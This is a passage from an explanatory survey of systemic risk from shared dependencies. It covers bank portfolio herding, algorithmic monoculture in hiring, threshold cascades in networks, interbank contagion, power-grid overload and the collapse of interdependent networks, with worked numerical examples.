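In Wagner's 2009 model, a bank that fails alongside others has to sell its assets at a lower price, so it has a private reason to be different. Moving towards the average portfolio also makes a bank more like the banks on the far side of the average and less like the specialists it leaves behind. These effects partly cancel, and some banks end up too similar to the average while others end up too different from it. Banks again tend to be too similar when joint failures also hurt the wider economy, for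 instance through a credit crunch. Whether banks herd too much therefore depends on how much of the damage falls outside the banks.

Cadenas and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept Wagner's arithmetic but point out that banks and regulators usually assess diversification by value at risk, the standard loss estimate. By that measure, moderate diversification generally lowers each bank's risk, and it does not raise the system's risk if the two banks' positions are added together. But adding them assumes that one bank's surplus covers the other's shortfall, which is true of a merged bank but not of two separate ones. The pooled total is the same whether the banks hold separate assets or the same mix, so it cannot reflect the change that worried Wagner. The objection does help explain why banks converge, since a regulator who relies on value at risk will reward them for it.

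### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

In the bank models, the harm comes from rare disasters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared dependency can also lower the average quality of decisions on ordinary days.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they receive the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

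A small case shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let that factor be 2 for the human evaluators, who then put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and about 2.17 for the algorithm, which does so 60 percent of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

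| A firm's own method | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival chooses. So both choose it and get 61.8 each, but they would each have gotten 62.1 if both had used human evaluators. Their combined total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver.

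When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second-ranked candidate because the first has already been hired. If the algorithm ranks a good candidate too low, both firms pass that person over. An independent evaluator gives the second firm some chance of catching the mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur if two conditions hold. One, a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Equivalently, the firm hiring second must prefer an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. The other, a preference for weaker competition, is that the second firm must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates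 available.

The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as a human evaluator. Under the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers a human. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm has no preference between the two. At that point, two firms sharing the algorithm do exactly as well in total as a human-guided firm hiring first plus a human-guided firm hiring second after an algorithm-guided rival. Under the second condition, the firm hiring second would do better if its rival were also human-guided, so two firms using human evaluators do better in total than two sharing the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if both used human evaluators.

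This happens only within a band of accuracy, which in the three-candidate case means the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Below that band, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm keeps its human evaluator. Above it, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than using two independent human evaluators.

### How far the hiring result reaches

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for any three candidates if a ranking comes from adding normal noise or Laplacian noise, which has somewhat heavier tails, to the candidates' true values. They can fail with Laplacian noise and 15 candidates, where a firm may do better with the same ranking as its rival than with an equally accurate independent one. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and a firm always does best with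 the most accurate ranking available. The conclusion depends on the shape of the noise, as the bank results depended on the shape of the losses.

The harm also tends to be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The percentages mean little by themselves because they depend on what counts as zero value. In the case above, the loss is about half a percent, but if the candidates were worth 50, 0 and −50 after wages, the same loss would be more than 2 percent.

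*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper) shows that if no candidate has negative value, firms that each choose their own best source of advice achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. If the firms' actual hires include people who account for at least half of that best value, the bound holds at once. Otherwise, most of the value was still available, and firms could have gained it by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since none of them wanted to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

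Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, and for ordinary errors it is. But the guarantee assumes that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without such a limit on bias, the loss can be arbitrarily large. A systematic bias in a widely used algorithm is the kind of shared defect critics worry about.

Independent judgement can have a much larger advantage when there are many firms. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), found that independent evaluations come close to selecting only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. An applicant gets a job if any firm's score is high enough, so a good applicant has many chances. Shared scoring benefits applicants in a different way, because anyone who scores well with one firm scores well with all of them, and so everyone who gets a job gets it at their first-choice firm. Independent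 scoring also selects better applicants only if scoring errors have thin tails. If the tails are heavy, the highest of many scores is mostly luck, and independent firms hire almost at random. Heavy tails therefore weaken the case for diversity among employers, although they strengthen it among banks.

Raghavan, who co-wrote the original result, qualifies it further with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Independent errors are implausible to begin with. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate people with foreign accents, so replacing one algorithm with many humans would still leave correlated mistakes. Firms can also profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm missed, which gives them an incentive to seek their own information. This correction works only if the decision-maker responds to the incentive. *When Shippers Become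 Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments with coordination games in which human players made more varied choices when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models' choices stayed as similar as before.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, though they may be different people. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied hiring algorithms from the employer's side, and that empirical work on applicants is lacking.

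Hedden and Raghavan find the most persuasive objection to sharing to be that it can hinder learning. If everyone relies on the same record and a good option happens to do badly at first, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. Groups with separate records are less likely to all have the same bad luck. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of this problem, several independent algorithms identified the better of two options more reliably than one shared algorithm.

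Hedden and Raghavan's strongest reply to the case for diversity is that a shared algorithm can combine the estimates of independent ones. They simulated 1,000 candidates and gave every firm a noisy estimate of each candidate's value. Averaging all the firms' estimates into one common score produced the best hires. Using separate estimates was almost as good, and using a single estimate shared by all firms was worse than either. Pooling keeps information that an ordinary shared algorithm discards, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would always be practical, because somebody has to collect all that information and pay for it. Pooling also leaves every firm dependent on one system, so a software fault or a corrupted data feed would affect all of them at once.

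## How one failure spreads through a network

In a network model of contagion, each component is a node, and a link joins two nodes if the failure of one can harm the other. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts worked out one of the simplest rules for how failures travel along these links. He was thinking mainly of people who copy their neighbours' decisions, but he pointed out that the same rule covers failures in power grids and other engineered systems.

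Each node has a threshold φ and fails once the failed share of its neighbours reaches φ. If φ is 0.18, a node with five links fails as soon as one neighbour does, since one fifth is 0.20. A node with six links fails only after a second neighbour does, since one sixth is about 0.167. Watts calls a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail, which means it has at most 1/φ links. He calls the others stable.

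When one node fails in a very large random network, the early failures are so scattered that hardly any node has two failed neighbours. The cascade can therefore grow only through vulnerable nodes, those that fail when a single neighbour fails. It dies out unless each newly failed node causes, on average, more than one other node to fail.

### From 0.91 to 1.71

Call that average R. Write pₖ for the share of nodes with k links and z for the average number of links. A link is more likely to lead to a node that has many links, so the neighbour at its far end has k links with probability kpₖ/z. If that neighbour is vulnerable, it fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. Adding this up over the vulnerable nodes gives the factor by which failures multiply in each round:

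R = Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / z, for k up to 1/φ.

When links are placed at random, pₖ follows the Poisson distribution, e⁻ᶻzᵏ/k!. With an average of six links per node, about 16.1 percent of nodes have exactly five, and they contribute 5 × 4 × 0.161 / 6 = 0.54 to R. The same calculation gives the other contributions.

| Links | Share of nodes | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.09 |
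| 4 | 13.4% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 16.1% | 0.54 |
| 6 | 16.1% | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.18, only nodes with up to five links are vulnerable, so R is the sum of the first four rows, 0.91. A single failure then brings down about 18 others on average, however large the network is. If a shared stress lowers every threshold to 0.15, nodes with six links become vulnerable too, because one sixth exceeds 0.15, and R rises to 1.71. Under Watts's equations, a single random failure then has about an 87 percent chance of setting off a global cascade, meaning one that takes in a sizeable fraction of even an infinite network. In practice the cascade takes in nearly the whole network, because stable nodes also fail once several of their neighbours have failed.

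The stress alone doesn't cause any failures. But if one random node out of 10,000 fails every month, and the stress occurs in 1 month out of 100, the correlation between any two nodes' failures is about 0.8. Nearly all of their joint failures happen in the stressed months.

A shared cause can also set off a cascade by knocking out many nodes at once. The condition on R assumes a tiny initial failure, but *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that a sufficiently large one produces a large cascade whatever the threshold. With φ back at 0.18, a few hundred scattered failures among a million nodes are enough. Each starts a small cascade that would have died out alone, but together they leave some six-link nodes with two failed neighbours.

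### Uneven buffers and misleading records

Diversity can make this kind of system less safe. If half the nodes have a threshold of 0.15 and the other half 0.21, the average is still 0.18, but R rises from 0.91 to 1.04 and global cascades become possible. Nodes with six links, which spread failure well, become vulnerable in the weaker half, while only those with five links stop being vulnerable in the stronger half. Watts found that more varied thresholds generally make a network more prone to cascades.

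Variation in the number of links has the opposite effect, at least when the first failure is random. A node that is vulnerable because it has few links can't pass the failure on to many others. A first failure at a hub is more dangerous. If a hub has 20 neighbours with four links each, it accounts for a quarter of each neighbour's links, so its failure is enough to topple all 20 at a threshold of 0.18. Burkholz, Garas and Schweitzer (2015), in *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk*, studied a variant in which a node's total damage is fixed and divided among its neighbours, so each of the 20 would take only a twentieth of the hub's damage. They concluded that dividing damage this way could reduce systemic risk significantly.

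Global cascades occur only within a limited range of links per node. At a threshold of 0.18, the formula gives a range of about 1.0 to 5.8. Below this range, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread widely. More links per node mean fewer vulnerable nodes, so above the range there are too few to sustain a global cascade.

Cascades near the lower edge of the window come in all sizes, so moderate ones give some warning, but those near the upper edge either stay tiny or take down nearly everything. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 links per node. In one trial the cascade brought down the whole system, and in all the others it stayed small. (The formula places these networks just outside the window, but it is exact only for infinite networks.) An engineer who had seen only the small cascades would have called the system very stable, and the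 shock that brought it down would not have looked unusual beforehand.

### Banks that lend to each other

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) applies Watts's threshold model to banks. In its simulations, each bank has 20 percent of its assets in loans to other banks, spread evenly over its borrowers, and capital worth 4 percent of its assets. When a borrower defaults, the lender gets nothing back. If one borrower defaults, a bank with four borrowers loses 5 percent of its assets and fails, while a bank with ten loses 2 percent and survives. The threshold is therefore 4/20, or 0.2, of a bank's borrowers.

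One study simulated random networks of 1,000 banks, wiping out all of one bank's assets except its loans to other banks. It ran the simulation 1,000 times for each average number of links per bank and counted a run as contagion if more than 5 percent of banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 0.8, when banks averaged three or four links. When they averaged more than eight, contagion occurred in at most 5 of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time.

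Extra links between banks make contagion rarer because they split each loss among more banks. In a disease model, by contrast, extra contacts only give an infection more ways to spread. But extra links also expose each surviving bank to more of the failures. A bank that lends to ten others is safe when only one has failed, but three defaults cost it 6 percent of its assets. Once a third of all banks have failed, it can expect about three of its borrowers to be among them.

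Averaged over all shocks, far fewer banks fail in the densely linked system. Its total collapses account for at most 5 bank failures per shock, compared with over 600 at the peak. As with the five banks that shared one portfolio, a regulator would prefer fewer links only if it considered total collapse very much worse than partial collapse.

This result depends on the simulations' assumption that a bank adding a borrower lends less to each of the others. If a new link means extra lending, some of the benefit disappears. If total lending grows faster than the number of links, more links always make contagion more likely, though Gai and Kapadia thought this case implausible. They also noted that studies of real financial networks reported an average of about 15 links, which would put those networks near or beyond the upper edge of the window.

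A recession can push such a system back into the window where contagion is possible. If every bank loses capital worth 1 percent of its assets, the remaining 3 percent no longer protects a bank with six borrowers, since one default costs it 3.3 percent. Gai and Kapadia found that thinner capital buffers widen the window and raise the chance of contagion within it. In a later version of the paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), they concluded that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future resilience.

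### How large a shock the links can absorb

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the same links between banks can protect a system from small shocks and expose it to large ones. In their model, each of n banks normally earns a and must first pay v to outside creditors, such as depositors, which leaves a surplus of a − v. If one bank suffers a loss and can't repay the other banks in full, they must cover the shortfall from their own surpluses. A shock counts as large when the loss exceeds n(a − v), the combined surplus of all the banks.

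Take ten banks with a surplus of 1 each, so that the critical loss is 10. They can all lend to each other equally, or form two separate groups of five, or stand in a ring in which each bank borrows only from the next. If the loans are large enough to carry the losses, these are the numbers of banks that fail:

| Network | Loss of 7.5 | Loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten linked equally | 1 | 10 |
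| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |

At a loss of 7.5, the first bank hit in the fully linked network covers 1 and passes on 6.5, or 0.72 to each of the other nine, which they can all cover. In the ring, one creditor takes the whole 6.5. It covers 1, fails, and passes on 5.5, and so on until the eighth bank absorbs the last 0.5. A loss of 12 uses up the combined surplus of the fully linked banks, and they all fail. The two groups now do better because the loss can't reach the second group.

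However, separating the banks doesn't reduce the loss. Depositors at the bank hit by the shock lose 2 if all ten banks are linked and 7 if the banks are in two groups. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a network by the number of failures because, in their model, a depositor's loss is a transfer, while a bank's failure also destroys the future value of its project. A government that insures deposits might judge the network differently.

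If the same loss hits p banks at once, the critical size falls to n(a − v)/p. With two banks hit, it is 5 instead of 10. The fully linked network can absorb a loss of 7.5 at one bank, but a loss of 7.5 at each of two banks brings down all ten. Dense links work well when banks get into trouble at different times. Banks that hold similar assets are more likely to get into trouble together, and the links that would have spread out one bank's loss then help bring down the rest.

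### Losses that shrink and losses that grow

How far a cascade spreads also depends on what passes along the links. A loss on a loan normally shrinks as it spreads. May and Arinaminpathy (2009), in *Systemic risk: the dynamics of model banking systems*, analysed a system of 25 banks with an average of 4.8 links per bank and 20 percent of assets in loans to other banks. If one bank loses all its outside investments, each of its lenders loses a loan worth about 4.2 percent of the lender's assets. Lenders with capital equal to 3 percent of their assets fail, but that capital absorbs most of the loss. They pass on only the remaining 1.2 percent, split among an average of 4.8 creditors. Each creditor loses about a quarter of 1 percent of its assets, and the cascade stops.

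Haldane and May's general rule is that each round of lending losses is weaker than the last by a factor of roughly z, the number of creditors. Gai and Kapadia assumed that a failed bank repays nothing, so in their cascades every failure passes on the full 4.2 percent and the losses don't weaken. They defended this assumption as realistic in the middle of a crisis, when nobody knows how much a failed bank will eventually repay and lenders assume the worst. When they allowed partial repayment, contagion became less likely, but the broad pattern remained.

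Simulations based on actual or estimated lending data have produced mixed results. Gai and Kapadia cite studies that found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. Sasidevan and Bertschinger, in *Systemic Risk: Fire-Walling Financial Systems Using Network-Based Approaches*, report the economist Christian Upper's view that there is little evidence that distress spreads through interbank loans. His view raises serious doubt about contagion through lending, but it does not extend to the other ways banks can harm each other.

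One of those is forced selling. When a failed bank's assets are sold, their price falls, which hurts every bank that holds the same assets, even if it never lent to the failed bank. Gai and Kapadia added a rule under which the price falls 10 percent once failed banks have sold a tenth of the system's outside assets. Outside assets make up 80 percent of each bank's assets, so a 5 percent fall in their price wipes out the bank's capital, which equals 4 percent of its assets. With 1,000 banks, the first failure costs each of the others less than 0.1 percent of its assets. By the 49th failure, the price has fallen just over 5 percent, and the remaining 951 banks fail together, even if none of them has lent to another.

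Haldane and May thought falling asset prices were almost surely more important than lending losses. But when Gai and Kapadia added forced sales to their simulations, the main results changed little, partly because contagion already reached nearly every bank without those sales when failed banks repaid nothing. Gai and Kapadia also thought their rule for forced sales understated the effect, since troubled banks usually start selling before they fail.

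The damage depends on whether a price fall stays within one kind of asset. May and Arinaminpathy gave each of their 25 model banks five kinds of asset, with each kind shared by five banks. When one kind collapsed and the others kept their value, forced sales stopped at the five banks that held it. The researchers then assumed that a failed bank's other assets would also lose a very small amount of value, as they might if investors were nervous. If a second bank failed while holding one of these assets, the asset's price fell sharply everywhere. Even a tiny initial loss of confidence could then lead to a cascade across the system. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a second failure turns a small loss into a large one, but that is a reasonable simplification of a panic.

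Panic can also cut off funding. One bank calls in its loans to other banks, or shortens their terms, and the borrowers then do the same to their own borrowers. Haldane and May note that this kind of shock doesn't weaken as it spreads. Glasserman and Young, in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, contrast the US government's 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, ostensibly to prevent a cascade of defaults, with the failure of Lehman Brothers that year, which led to a run on funding. The lending models above don't include runs because they hold the network of loans fixed while the banks fail.

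### When the work moves to the neighbours

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts to other lines and can overload them. Hospitals can overload their neighbours in the same way when they divert patients.

Suppose ten identical lines share a load equally, and each can carry 20 percent more than its normal share. If one fails, the other nine carry 11 percent more and hold. If two fail at once, the remaining eight would have to carry 25 percent more, so they all fail.

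Load sharing changes which kind of correlation is more dangerous. Without it, the ten components with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1 were far more likely to all fail together under a common shock than under the varying conditions of the beta-binomial model. If they share a load like the ten lines, any two failures cause all ten to fail. Total collapse then happens in 4,480 of a million trials under the common shock, barely more than the 4,266 for independent failures. Under the beta-binomial model it happens in 20,960, nearly five times as many as under the common shock, because double failures are far more common.

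In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai (2002) proposed a model for networks more complicated than ten parallel lines. Every node sends one unit of traffic to every other node along the shortest route, and a node's load is the traffic that passes through it. Its capacity is 1 + α times its load in the intact network, so α is the spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic shifts to the new shortest routes, the loads change, and any node above its capacity fails in the next round. In networks with very uneven loads, Motter and Lai found that the loss of a single key node could bring down all or much of the system. The review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) adds that in networks with a few very well-connected nodes, the damage depends strongly on which node fails first.

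Overload can also cause failures in distant parts of a network without first causing neighbours to fail. In Watts's model, failures spread one link at a time, but when load is rerouted, the new shortest route may run through a distant part of the network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) describes a strongly nonlocal cascade in a network with 50 percent spare capacity, where an operator watching only the area around the first failure would have missed where the next ones occurred.

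Engineers object to shortest-route models because electricity divides among all available routes according to their impedance, which is roughly their resistance to alternating current. Suppose 100 megawatts must travel between two towns, with a direct line of impedance 2 and a detour of impedance 3. The direct line carries 60 megawatts and the detour 40. A shortest-route model puts all 100 on the direct line. Under the capacity rule, a detour with no other traffic would then have no capacity, so it would fail as soon as the direct line did. A real detour would already be carrying 40 megawatts, and it would survive only if it could carry all 100.

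Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well a map of a power network's connections shows its vulnerability. They subjected networks to random failures and deliberate attacks, then measured the damage by typical path length, loss of connectivity, and blackout size in a model of cascading failure. The first two measures use only the map. The researchers concluded that measures based on the map alone can be misleading, and called for more comparisons with higher-fidelity models before drawing firm conclusions. *Comparing the Topological and Electrical Structure of the North American Electric Power Infrastructure* (2011) and *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) took up the same question.

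The objection is strongest against attempts to identify a grid's most dangerous nodes from a map. It is compatible with the idea of overload itself, since Hines and colleagues calculated blackout sizes using a model in which failures cascade.

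## How networks that depend on each other collapse

A power grid can fail through its dependence on other networks as well as through overload. It needs a communications network to control it, and that network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what can happen when two networks rely on each other like this. They found that a slightly larger initial loss can take the pair from partly working to not working at all, whereas a single network would decline gradually.

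The model has two kinds of link. A connectivity link joins a node to others in its own network, as a power line joins two stations. A node can lose some of these links and keep working as long as the rest still connect it to the largest connected part of the network, which physicists call the giant component. A dependency link joins a node to a partner in the other network, and if either partner fails, the other fails too, even if its connectivity links are intact. Each power station has one partner, a control computer chosen at random. The model leaves out the overloads and thresholds of the earlier cascades.

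### A cascade in fifteen rounds

Suppose each network has an average of four connectivity links per node, placed at random, and an accident destroys 40 percent of the power stations. The computers that depend on them also fail. In the first round, the grid breaks up, and some undamaged stations lose their connection to the giant component and stop working, leaving 53 percent of the original stations working. The computers that depend on the newly failed stations then fail. This breaks up the communications network in different places from the grid, because its links run differently. More computers are cut off, the stations that depend on them fail, and the grid fragments again.

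Buldyrev and colleagues' equations give the share of station-computer pairs that still work after each round:

| Round | Network that breaks up | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | 53% |
| 2 | Communications | 43% |
| 3 | Power | 39% |
| 5 | Power | 34% |
| 8 | Communications | 30% |
| 11 | Power | 25% |
| 13 | Power | 18% |
| 14 | Communications | 11% |
| 15 | Power | 0% |

The loss per round shrinks to 1.4 percentage points in the eighth round, then grows again. An operator watching the first eight rounds could easily conclude that the cascade was dying out.

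A grid with no dependency links would have stopped at 53 percent, and a pair of networks with identical wiring would have too. In the identical pair, the second network would break in the same places as the first and disconnect no additional nodes.

### Why there is no small surviving part

Write p for the share of nodes left after the initial damage, k for the average number of connectivity links per node, and P for the share of pairs still working at the end. A pair works if it escaped the initial damage, its station has a link to at least one working station, and its computer has a link to at least one working computer. A station has on average kP links to working stations. Because the links are random, the chance that it has none is exp(−kP), where exp means e raised to that power. The computer has the same chance of having none, so

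P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

*Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) proved the general version for n networks, in which the exponent is n instead of 2. For a single network, the exponent is 1.

The equation is easier to read when solved for p:

p = P / (1 − exp(−kP))².

This gives p, the share of nodes that must escape the initial damage for a share P to work at the end. In a single network, without the square, p falls towards 1/k as P falls to zero, so the working part can shrink gradually to nothing as the damage increases. With the square, p falls only until kP is about 1.256, where p is about 2.455/k, and then rises again as P gets smaller. For k = 4, this minimum is 61 percent of nodes escaping the damage, which keeps 31 percent of the pairs working. Keeping only 10 percent working would require 92 percent to escape, because such a small working part has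 too few links to hold together in both networks at once. But with so little damage, the cascade stops much earlier, at a far larger working part. When fewer than 61 percent escape, the only solution is P = 0.

With four links per node, a single network keeps a giant component until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes, while a coupled pair of networks collapses after losing about 39 percent. In the coupled pair, a loss of 38 percent leaves 37 percent of the node pairs working, and a loss of 39 percent leaves none. A single network that lost 39 percent of its nodes would still have 54 percent working. Three fully interdependent networks collapse after a loss of only 23 percent.

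A single network with a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, usually survives random failures better than one with evenly spread links. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that when networks are coupled, those with hubs are more vulnerable than evenly linked ones with the same average number of links. A hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and for a given average, more hubs mean more of these poorly connected nodes.

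These thresholds are exact only for infinitely large networks. Close to the threshold, chance decides whether a finite pair survives.

### Partners and groups

Dependency links can also run within a single network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks*, give the example of companies that trade with one another, some of which have the same owner. If one company fails, the owner may be unable to go on financing the others. Parshani and colleagues modelled a network in which a share q of the nodes have a partner whose fate they share. With four connectivity links per node, their equations give these results:

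| Nodes with a partner | Initial loss that destroys the network | Nodes working just before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Almost none |
| 25% | 67% | Almost none |
| 50% | 50% | Almost none |
| 75% | 32% | 20% |
| All | 22% | 31% |

With few partners, failures still cascade, but the working part shrinks smoothly to nothing as the initial loss increases. Once q passes a critical value, the network collapses suddenly from a substantial size. That value is

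q_c = (k + 1 − √(2k + 1)) / k,

or one half when k = 4. A network with more connectivity links can have a larger share of partnered nodes before its collapse becomes sudden.

The 22 percent in the last row is consistent with the 39 percent for the power grid. When 22 percent of the nodes fail at random, their partners also fail, and together these failures remove 39 percent of the network before it starts to break up.

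*Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links* (Bashan, Parshani and Havlin, 2011) models a network in which every node belongs to a group of fixed size, and one failure brings down the whole group. Larger groups make the network much more fragile. With four links per node, the network collapses after an initial loss of 8 percent of its nodes if the groups have three members, 3 percent if they have four, and 1 percent if they have five. With groups of six, any failure destroys it. The assumption that a whole group fails together is often too strong for companies with a common owner, who can let one fail and keep the rest, but it fits cases where one member's failure disables the others.

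Dependence between two networks can also be stronger in one direction. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, considered a communications network in which every node needs the power grid, while only some grid nodes need the communications network. If the two networks are equally well connected, such as with four links per node, sudden collapse no longer occurs when fewer than about 21 percent of grid nodes need the communications network. The communications network instead shrinks gradually as damage to the grid increases. Engineers could therefore prevent a sudden collapse by making most power stations able to run without the communications network, even if every communications node still needed the grid.

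### The effect of distance

Random networks link nodes regardless of distance, but a power station is usually connected to nearby stations, and its control computer is probably nearby too. Physicists often model such local connections with a square lattice, in which each node is linked to its four nearest neighbours.

Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, placed one lattice on top of another and made each node depend on a random node within a distance r in the other lattice. When r is zero, the two lattices break in the same places, so the pair behaves like a single lattice, declining gradually and failing once it has lost 41 percent of its nodes. As r increases to about 8 lattice steps, the decline remains gradual but the pair becomes more fragile, until it fails after losing 26 percent. At longer distances, the collapse is sudden.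 When a node can depend on any node in the other lattice, the pair collapses after losing 32 percent of its nodes, and 60 percent are still working just before the collapse.

The pair is most fragile at medium distances because of how holes grow. By chance, some patch of the lattice has more failures than average and breaks away, leaving a hole. Nodes near the edge of the hole have lost neighbours on one side, and many also depend on partners inside it. As these nodes fail, the hole widens and can spread over the whole system. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, describe conditions in which a single hole above a critical radius destroys the whole system. The critical radius does not grow with the system, so a hole covering a tiny fraction of a large enough system can destroy all of it.

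When nodes depend on distant partners in another network, lattices are more vulnerable to sudden collapse than random networks. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, found that if partners are chosen at random, two lattices collapse suddenly however small the share of dependent nodes. Random networks with the same number of links collapse suddenly only if more than half their nodes are dependent. A lattice close to its breaking point loses a large part of its giant component (the largest connected group of nodes) for each extra node removed, so even weak feedback from the other lattice is enough to make it collapse. The sudden drop is smaller when fewer nodes are dependent.

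Buldyrev and colleagues published their model in *Nature* in 2010, and an objection based on geography followed within about a year. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) showed that coupling two networks with only local links can make the decline less sharp than in a single network, and noted that real transport and telephone networks may resemble lattices more than random networks. The later lattice results show why this objection holds only when partner nodes are close together.

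The length of the links within each network also affects how suddenly the networks collapse. In *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of networks in which links become rarer with distance and each node depends on the node at the same position in the other network. The collapse was sudden when long links were common and gradual when most links were short. When each node instead depended on a randomly chosen node in the other network, the collapse was sudden in every case.

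Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the theory could not be tested on real infrastructure. They report a laboratory version with two superconducting networks, separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. As the temperature rises, each network on its own loses superconductivity gradually. When the two are coupled, heat from failing spots in one warms the other, and both lose superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature. The experiment shows that this kind of feedback can cause a sudden collapse in a physical system, but it doesn't show whether power grids and their control networks have enough of it to collapse this way.

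### When the other network absorbs the load

Connections between networks can also carry load, as a line between two power grids does. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) found that a moderate number of these connections makes each network safer.

The simulations used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load. Grains land on random nodes, and a node with as many grains as links topples and sends one grain along each link. Its neighbours may then topple too. A small fraction of the moving grains disappears, which keeps the system from filling up. There were two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links within its own network, and some had an extra link to the other network.

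As the share of nodes linked to a second network rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of the first network fell by about 70 percent. Most cascades are small, so the second network could usually absorb the load sent to it. Above that share, the chance rose again because more load came back across the links and large cascades that began in the second network spread more easily to the first.

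Each extra link also lets the nodes it connects hold more sand, so the system carries more load on average and the largest cascades across both networks get bigger. Brummitt and colleagues separated this effect from that of the connection itself by moving existing links instead of adding new ones. The largest cascades then did not grow significantly. New lines between real grids usually come with extra capacity and demand, so they can still make the largest cascades bigger.

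The best number of links between two grids therefore depends on whose risk is being reduced. An owner worried about large blackouts in one grid would want some links, even though they make small cascades more common, while a regulator worried about the largest blackout across both grids might want fewer. The two owners may also disagree. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network was safest when about 5 percent of nodes had links to the other network, and the larger-capacity network was safest when about 30 percent did.

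The sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity, so the 7.5 percent figure is not a design target for real grids. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two connected grids in the southeastern United States, which had eight lines between them. Adding eight more lines in the model made the largest cascades in one of the grids smaller.

### When the other network provides control

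A communications network can fail along with a power grid, but it also lets operators find overloaded lines and reduce demand or generation before more lines fail. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, added this benefit to a model with more realistic electricity flows. Paul Hines, who worked on the paper, had shown in earlier tests that maps alone can mislead engineers about a grid's weak points.

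The simulations used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. The control network was a copy of the grid with 10 percent of its links rewired, since real control networks tend to follow the geography of the grids they serve. Random failures removed 5 percent of the nodes, and power shifted to other lines. Every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from all the nodes it could still reach and calculated the smallest cuts that would relieve the overloads. If the grid split into islands, each island could keep operating by balancing its own supply and demand. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, by contrast, every node outside the giant component fails.

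Korkali and colleagues then varied the share of power nodes with a connection to the control network, under three assumptions about how failures cross between the two:

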